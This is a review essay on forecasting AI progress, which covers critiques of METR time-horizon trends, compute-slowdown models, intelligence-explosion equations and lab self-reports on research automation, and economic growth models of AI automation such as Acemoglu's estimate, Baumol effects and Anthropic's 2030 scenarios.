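Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working or competing with others, and few penalise mistakes or require the worker to economise on a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

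Biased timing would make the doubling time wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task, for example because outsiders lose more time on long projects. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, since AI could improve faster at tidy work than at messy work.

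OpenAI's internal data give some idea of the difference. The company estimates how long research tasks given to its agents would take a person and how often the agents succeed. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

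In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for failures that ambiguous requests and faulty tools may have caused. When direct measurements of METR horizons are missing, forecasters sometimes estimate them from a general index of AI ability. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. He thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

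OpenAI's numbers suggest that the trend depends on the success rate used to measure it, because agents became much better at long tasks but barely more reliable on short ones. If METR's type of curve fits the company's two groups of tasks, and the tasks in them are typically about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long respectively, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same assumptions, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

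This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But it may explain why people looking at the same company disagree about how fast AI is improving. People who can check the output and discard failures will notice the doubling every five months, while those who need dependable work will have seen little change.

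AI could be further behind in work outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A field that lags software by two orders of magnitude is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach software's present level in about 27 months if its horizon doubled every four months, or 47 months if it doubled every seven. Extrapolating from software therefore gives an early date for the economy as a whole, even without counting the time firms take to adopt AI. Lifland and colleagues question whether any finite horizon guarantees an Automated Coder, and their doubt applies more strongly to occupations that METR hardly tests.

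### If computing power grows more slowly

All these extrapolations assume that whatever has driven progress will continue. Continued growth in computing power is the easiest assumption to question, since chips, electricity or money could run short. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in that growth would delay AI reaching longer time horizons.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, written *AC*, where *C* is the computation used for training and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms. Researchers improve *A* by running experiments, which also need computing power:

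d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the computation used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows the growth of both parts of effective compute. Horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates in the past, from which Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

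Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about 4 OOM. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill's team doesn't consider two families decisive.

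The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power, which imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require happen after growth slows.

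The dates are already somewhat outdated. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would reach one month in 2028, before the no-slowdown date of 2029. But we can still apply the proportional rule to the newer figures. If growth in computing power halved today and the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a one-month horizon would be 27 months away and a one-year horizon 56 months away.

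The recent acceleration doesn't fit the rule well. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, then by the rule computing power should be growing about 75% faster than before. But Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply growth of only 0.6 OOM a year, close to the rate Aschenbrenner took from earlier trends. The rule could still hold if total computing power for research has grown faster than that of the largest training runs. Otherwise, some of the acceleration probably came from reinforcement learning or another source that the model doesn't treat separately. If that source also runs out around 2028, progress could slow by more than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

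Progress could also slow by less than their forecast implies. Their model assumes that computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve, so AI that does research cannot by itself start a runaway acceleration. If AI can find better algorithms without a matching increase in experiments, a shortage of chips would delay AI with long time horizons by less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

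## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending the past trend in AI progress in a straight line assumes that the effort behind it will keep growing at the same pace. Until recently that effort came from people, who used more computing power each year. If AI systems do part of the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress may speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use better algorithms almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

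### The research equation

Most of these models start from the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to study a slowdown in computing power. Economists also use it for progress in other industries:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

As before, *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *E* is now the number of researchers, human or AI, instead of the computing power for experiments, so λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With a higher β, the percentage falls as the software gets better.

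While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E*, and leaving out a constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is less than β, growth slows as software improves, and the burst of progress ends. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is greater than β, every improvement speeds up the next, and growth is hyperbolic. Many papers write this last condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is λ/β.

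The equation also gives a date. Call the growth rate *g*. Each 1% rise in *A* raises *g* by (λ − β)%, and *A* itself rises at the rate *g*, so d*g*/d*t* = (λ − β)*g*². This means that 1/*g* falls by λ − β every year. It reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after

blow-up time = 1 / ((λ − β) × starting growth rate)

If software quality triples every year (a continuous growth rate of about 1.1) and λ − β is 0.25, the blow-up time is 1 / (0.25 × 1.1), or about 3.6 years.

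| Years after full automation | Software quality with feedback | Software quality if it just triples yearly | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 24 | 9 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 1,070 | 27 | 5.7 times |
| 3.5 | about 500,000 | 47 | 27 times |

The date depends heavily on the small difference between two uncertain numbers, λ and β. If λ − β were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the blow-up would take nine years, and if the difference were slightly below zero, there would be no blow-up.

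### Estimates of the exponents

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. From the same starting point, growth in the model becomes infinite at 19 months, according to Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

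The evidence for these exponents is limited. The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. Computing power was also growing fast in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

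A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double. Other models cap λ at 1. Lowering it to 1 while keeping the same *r* would make the wait until every date 40% longer.

The problem gets worse with very many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, so those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, a λ of 1.40 would imply progress 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises this feature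 of the standard models. Extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful tasks that they can do at the same time, and the results can then be combined. There is probably a limit to how far that can go. Even so, Epoch AI expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

### Why growth would slow before the blow-up date

Using the equation doesn't require assuming that software quality can become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chips have a maximum speed, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. They don't know how much progress is possible before that happens.

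The length of each round of the feedback loop is another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new three-month training run, growth could not become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement was.

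Software progress could still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues analyse a version of the equation with a fixed delay and find that the logarithm of software quality grows exponentially in the long run. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and a three-month delay, the number of orders of magnitude gained would double about every six months. Developers could also shorten this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The blow-up date is therefore best understood as a date by which the equation must have stopped being accurate. Software might improve by many orders of magnitude before then, or by very few.

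### Davidson's 2023 model

The calculations above start once AI does all the research. Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy models the approach to that point, across the gap of 4 OOM between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The effective compute of the largest training run is

software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

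AI can do part of the research on software and chips, and it can increase economic output, which pays for larger training runs. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, so the rest of the gap takes less time to cross.

This feedback cut his estimate from 12 years to 5 by raising the average speed from about 0.33 to 0.8 OOM a year. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median crossing took 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The median is below his 5-year best guess partly because AI that can do every task may be fairly easy to train, in which case the gap cannot be large. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

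His own estimate had the same median as the model's, 3 years, but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened the range because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI. The model also treats software and computing power as inputs to progress but leaves out data.

Even if AI goes quickly from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, it may not get there soon. Davidson's model had a median of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Cotra's biological anchors implied with the same assumptions about how hard such AI is to train. Larger spending and AI's help with research both contributed to the difference. But 2043 was still 20 years away when he published, and the crossing from 20% to all tasks took only a few of those years. Most of the wait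 came before AI could do 20% of tasks, when it did little to speed up its own development. Someone who thinks AI is already close to 20% should put more weight on the crossing time and less on 2043.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish some figures on how much of their research AI now does. The table lists several of these self-reported figures, collected by Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

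| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
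| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their productivity gain from AI | About 4 times, in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of work by AI agents per human workday | 3.1 by mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |

These figures are good evidence that AI is doing far more of the work than it did a year ago, but weaker evidence that research is moving faster. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if code has become easy to write. OpenAI says in its report that growth in computing power makes its figures harder to interpret and that bottlenecks remain.

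Staff estimates come closest to measuring speed, but people may judge their own productivity badly. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much less than Anthropic's staff reported. In an experiment published in 2025, METR found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such figures into a test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. For this to happen, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

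- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI
- the gain in AI capability from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest that the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The effect of capability on research productivity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

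Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to pass the test. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would be only 4% a point.

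Their conclusion could change, however, because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. One estimate they cite is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. A fourfold gain would then meet the threshold, though a twofold gain still wouldn't. Research inputs have probably also grown faster lately, which pushes the threshold back up. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

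The gain per point is probably rising too, because an extra point helps more once AI can carry out whole research tasks. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are likely approaching it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a simple count of researchers. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the best AI researchers in the world. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI could do half the tasks, people could concentrate on the other half, but they would still have to finish it, so even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could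 do nearly every task but never became more efficient, an AI company would have to spread a fixed number of chips across more and more work.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. For the share of tasks it is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, a figure that mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. It never does so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but does 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a similar list of what determines the speed-up in any research field: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

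Some forecasters are much more confident. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The calculations by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli don't rule out 2027, but they give little reason to prefer it to a later year, or to expect an explosion at all.

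AI could also speed up its own development without transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at the messier work that most people do. Better algorithms would then lead to still better algorithms and to striking results in mathematics, but most firms would see much less change.

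### Experiments need computing power as well as researchers

Perhaps the strongest objection to all of these models is that AI researchers learn mainly from experiments, and experiments need chips. A million artificial researchers sharing the same chips might not get much more done than a thousand. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that nearly all the rest went to experiments.

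To see how much this could matter, suppose research effort combines researchers and experiments, with researchers given a weight of *s*. If computing power is fixed, only the researchers' part grows with software quality, so the condition for acceleration becomes *s*λ > β. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, *s* has to be above 0.72. Another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' review puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If *s* equalled that share, *s*λ would be 0.47, far below β, and progress would gradually slow. This check is rough because the estimate of λ did not separate the two inputs, but it shows that the 17-month calculation depends on experiments not being a serious constraint.

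The usual reply is that experiments can be small. Researchers already test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, and AI might get better at this and also choose experiments more wisely. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This figure is also self-reported, but if it is roughly right, AI could learn more from the same number of chips.

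The strength of the reply depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little, so researchers who tested only tiny models might have underrated it. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. An attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49% is probably too high if they turn out to limit progress.

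Computing power can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and an economy whose extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a blow-up within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if automation advances fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to reach that point.

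Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because they depend on building things. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could still accelerate its own development, but at the pace of building chip factories rather than updating software.

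### How late an acceleration would become visible

Even if the equation were right and everyone knew its exponents, the date would be uncertain, because ideas arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, but more often as software improves. They stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. With the exponents from Chan and colleagues and ideas that each improve software by 10%, their formulas give an average blow-up time of 17 months, with a standard deviation of a little over 2 months. If each idea doubled software quality, the average would be 19 months and the standard deviation 7 months, because a few unusually short or long waits would matter much more.

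The uncertainty stays the same relative to the time left. When ideas arrive ten times as often, the average wait is a tenth as long, but the percentage error in estimating it is unchanged. The exponents are also uncertain. If λ − β could be only just above zero, the blow-up could be centuries away, and these possibilities make the average waiting time infinite. The median is still meaningful, so a forecaster should report that instead.

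Li and colleagues also calculate how many ideas an observer would need to see to tell an accelerating process from a steady one. They assume an ideal observer who sees every idea as it arrives and knows how often ideas came at the start. If each idea improves software by 10%, their approximate formula gives 29 ideas for a 5% error rate. On average, the 29th would arrive after about 11 of the 17 months, when software had improved 16-fold. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer would need about 130 ideas, but they would arrive within seven months. People outside an AI company see only papers, product releases and the figures the company chooses to publish, so they would probably notice later than the ideal observer.

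## Models that turn automation into economic growth

Even an AI system that speeds up its own development changes national output only through the work it does. Economists divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's medical history, then estimate how many AI will do and how much it will save on each. Their estimates run from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 15% or more. Many economists use similar mathematics, so much of this range comes from the numbers they assume.

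### Four numbers multiplied together

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, which he released in 2024. He multiplies four numbers:

gain in TFP = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving on each × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which compares several such estimates, lists his values as 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%. Their product is 0.66%, which is how much more productive AI would have made the economy after ten years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

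Acemoglu can multiply a task's share of spending by the cost saving from AI because of a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of spending and AI makes it 10% cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by about 0.1%. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that this is an approximation and may not be accurate enough when the gains are large.

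Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a result ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

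Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the differences compound. The largest difference is in the share of the economy that AI can affect. Raising that share to 60% of GDP while keeping Acemoglu's other numbers would give a gain of 2%.

Both estimates treat AI as a one-time improvement. Aghion and Bunel get 0.68 percentage points a year by spreading a 6.8% gain over ten years, and the formula doesn't imply that this growth would continue afterward. The formula also holds AI's abilities fixed, so a forecaster who expects AI to keep improving would have to raise the first three inputs over time.

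Even then, the formula couldn't produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them, and the cost of each fell to zero, TFP would rise by 57% using Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or 4.6% a year for ten years. This ceiling arises because the formula is an approximation for small changes, and here it is applied to an enormous one. To estimate what happens when AI makes much of the economy's work almost free, economists need a model of how tasks depend on one another.

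### When half the tasks become free

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks, all of which people do. AI then takes over a share *s* of them at no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

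If half the tasks become free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so twice as much of it gets done. If the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, as a pair of shoes needs a left and a right, σ would be 0 and output would only double, because doing more of the free tasks would add nothing. With a σ of 0.5, the extra free tasks are of some use, and output quadruples.

| σ | Output if 30% of tasks become free | If 50% do | If 90% do | Share of tasks that must become free to quadruple output |
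|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 10 times | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 22 times | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 4 times | 100 times | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4.2 times | 16 times | 10,000 times | 29% |

If σ were 1 or more, free tasks could stand in for scarce ones so easily that output would have no limit. Its value therefore matters a lot, but economists haven't measured it well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates fall both below and above 1.

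A fourfold rise in output is a change in the economy's size, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Quadrupling output requires growth of 15% a year if it takes ten years, but only 4.7% a year if it takes thirty. The same AI automating half of all tasks could therefore produce growth far faster than any rich country has ever had, or growth that a few of them have sometimes achieved.

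Growth continues only if automation does. In this model, the growth rate is roughly the rate at which the remaining human share of tasks shrinks, divided by 1 − σ. With a σ of 0.5, growth of 2% a year requires AI to take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 15% requires about 7%, and growth of 30% about 12%. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady indefinitely, even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this pattern in an influential paper that treats AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. The spinning jenny, electricity and computers may have roughly followed the same pattern.

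### Why one fast sector isn't enough

AI probably won't make all tasks free at once. Even if it makes some tasks cheaper very quickly, growth can soon fade as spending shifts to the other tasks, as it did in Trammell's economy of food and string quartets.

In the model above, this can happen quickly. Suppose half of spending at first goes on tasks whose cost halves every year, the other half goes on tasks whose cost never changes, and σ is 0.5. The economy grows by 37% in the first year. By the tenth year, the improving tasks are about 1,000 times as productive as at the start, but they receive just 3% of spending, so the economy grows by only 2.5%. In a review quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, Benjamin Jones makes a similar argument about farming. Machines now do a great deal of agricultural work, but food has become so cheap that further improvements barely affect GDP.

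Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it applies to research as well. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical laboratory that summarises papers and pipettes fluids into test tubes. If AI can do only the summarising, someone still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can come out. In a model by Aghion and his co-authors, AI that automates research can make growth explode, but they warn that a single essential step that is hard to improve can prevent this.

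However, the Baumol effect doesn't rule out a decade of very fast growth. In the example above, output grows almost fourfold in ten years, with most of the rise in the first four. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu include rapid automation as one route to explosive growth in the earlier version of their paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), though they acknowledge that its effect on growth is temporary.

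### If machines can do everything

The other routes to explosive growth depend on AI replacing human labour much more completely. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this to restart a feedback loop in which extra output supported more workers, who then produced more output. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, but with AI an economy could use its extra output to build more workers.

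The simplest model of such an economy has only one kind of input, capital, which includes machines, buildings and the chips that run AI. Its growth rate is

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues describe today's US economy as having a capital stock that is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value each year. A dollar of capital, together with the people who work with it, therefore produces about 29 cents a year. If capital could produce the same 29 cents without any people, and a quarter of output went into investment, the economy would grow by only about 2% a year. Growth of 30% would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year. So replacing every worker isn't enough for explosive growth unless the replacements also cost little compared with what they produce.

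Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that AI workers could expand the effective workforce by more than 10% a year. It assumes that computation costs no more than it did when the paper was written and that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain performs. AI workers would then be such a good investment that a disproportionate share of any extra income would go into making more of them. But the paper stresses that nobody knows how much computation an adequate substitute for a human worker would need. If it needed a hundred times as much as the brain performs, the argument would be far weaker.

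The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these models depend on a knife-edge assumption about how much output rises when an economy doubles everything it can build. If output less than doubles, because land or some other fixed resource is scarce, growth gradually slows to an ordinary rate. If output exactly doubles, growth is exponential, and if it more than doubles, growth is hyperbolic. On this view, explosive growth follows trivially from assuming that production no longer needs people and that returns don't diminish.

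The objection is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but it matters less over a decade. Suppose doubling capital raised output by only 87%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.9 instead of 1. After capital had grown a hundredfold, output per dollar of capital would have fallen by less than 40%. An economy growing by 30% a year would have slowed to about 17%, which is still very fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also reports that many growth models predict explosive growth under both constant and increasing returns, with or without delays to investment, provided AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

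In *AGI Scenarios*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine whether AI will ever automate all work. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can handle ever more complex ones. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually pass it and can do everything. In one simulation, full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year. In another, full automation takes only five years, and output ends up doubling every four years, which is almost the same growth rate. The rates are probably similar because once machines do everything, growth depends on investment and the productivity of capital, not on how quickly automation happened. If there is no limit to the complexity of human work, and enough very complex tasks remain, people always have work and wages may keep rising.

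Korinek and Suh also show that wages in their fast scenarios can fall before full automation if the building of new capital lags too far behind automation. Scarce resources that nobody can produce more of could limit growth too.

### Fast growth from partial automation

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines these approaches. In the model, investors pay for computing power because they expect automation to be profitable. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. GATE produced the simulations in which growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

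That result looks less surprising beside the simple model. Epoch AI describes bottlenecks with a parameter whose default value, −0.65, corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. If 30% of tasks became free at that σ, output would rise about 2.5-fold. Spread over five years, that alone would mean growth of about 20% a year. At a σ of 0.3, the same automation would raise output only 1.7-fold, or 11% a year. GATE is much more complex, since it includes building the capital that performs the automated tasks, but the comparison suggests that its result depends heavily on the speed of automation and the choice of σ. Epoch AI agrees that the timing of the acceleration depends on how strongly tasks hold one another back.

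Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) think tasks hold one another back a lot. In "Past Automation and Future A.I.", they study how much automation contributed to past growth and call the tasks that machines still do badly "weak links". According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti use evidence on how easily capital replaces labour to put an upper limit on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and then assume a value below 0.5.

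The online commentary *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls Jones and Tonetti's model a very reasonable way to measure the effect of past automation, but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. The model contains nothing specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago. An optimist can accept that tasks have always held one another back and still expect AI to do the tasks that held back earlier machines. A low σ also limits growth less as automation nears completion. Even with σ at 0.25, output would rise more than 400-fold if AI did 99% of tasks for free. Jones and Tonetti's evidence is therefore stronger against forecasts in which AI does a third or half of all work than against those in which it does nearly everything.

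### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones also helped build the model behind *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper gives three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
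| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
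| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The model's TFP results nearly match those from Acemoglu's formula. In the modest scenario, TFP rises by close to his estimate, but over six years instead of ten. GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also build more capital, such as data centres, to do the automated work.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of tasks and that firms used it for 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by January 2030, which requires it to double about every nine and a half months. It doubles about every 14 months in the substantial scenario and every 28 in the modest one. The 1.4% is rough, and they consider their estimate of the tasks AI could affect to be conservative, but the comparison shows how much the scenarios depend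 on adoption. Even in the extreme scenario, firms still do 40% of the work AI could affect without it.

The GDP estimates also depend on how much the capital stock grows when returns rise. The authors assume that a 1% rise in the rent owners can charge for capital increases the capital stock by 3%. They admit that this is a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but they chose it because companies can finance AI chips on world markets and build data centres in a year or two. GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI if the response were only 1%, and 43% higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return.

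Two other choices probably make the estimates too low. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also lets AI raise research output only by making the economy richer, so that a fixed share of GDP buys more research. This extra research makes workers just 0.6% more productive by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The authors call their innovation effects a likely lower bound because the model leaves out important ways research could speed up automation.

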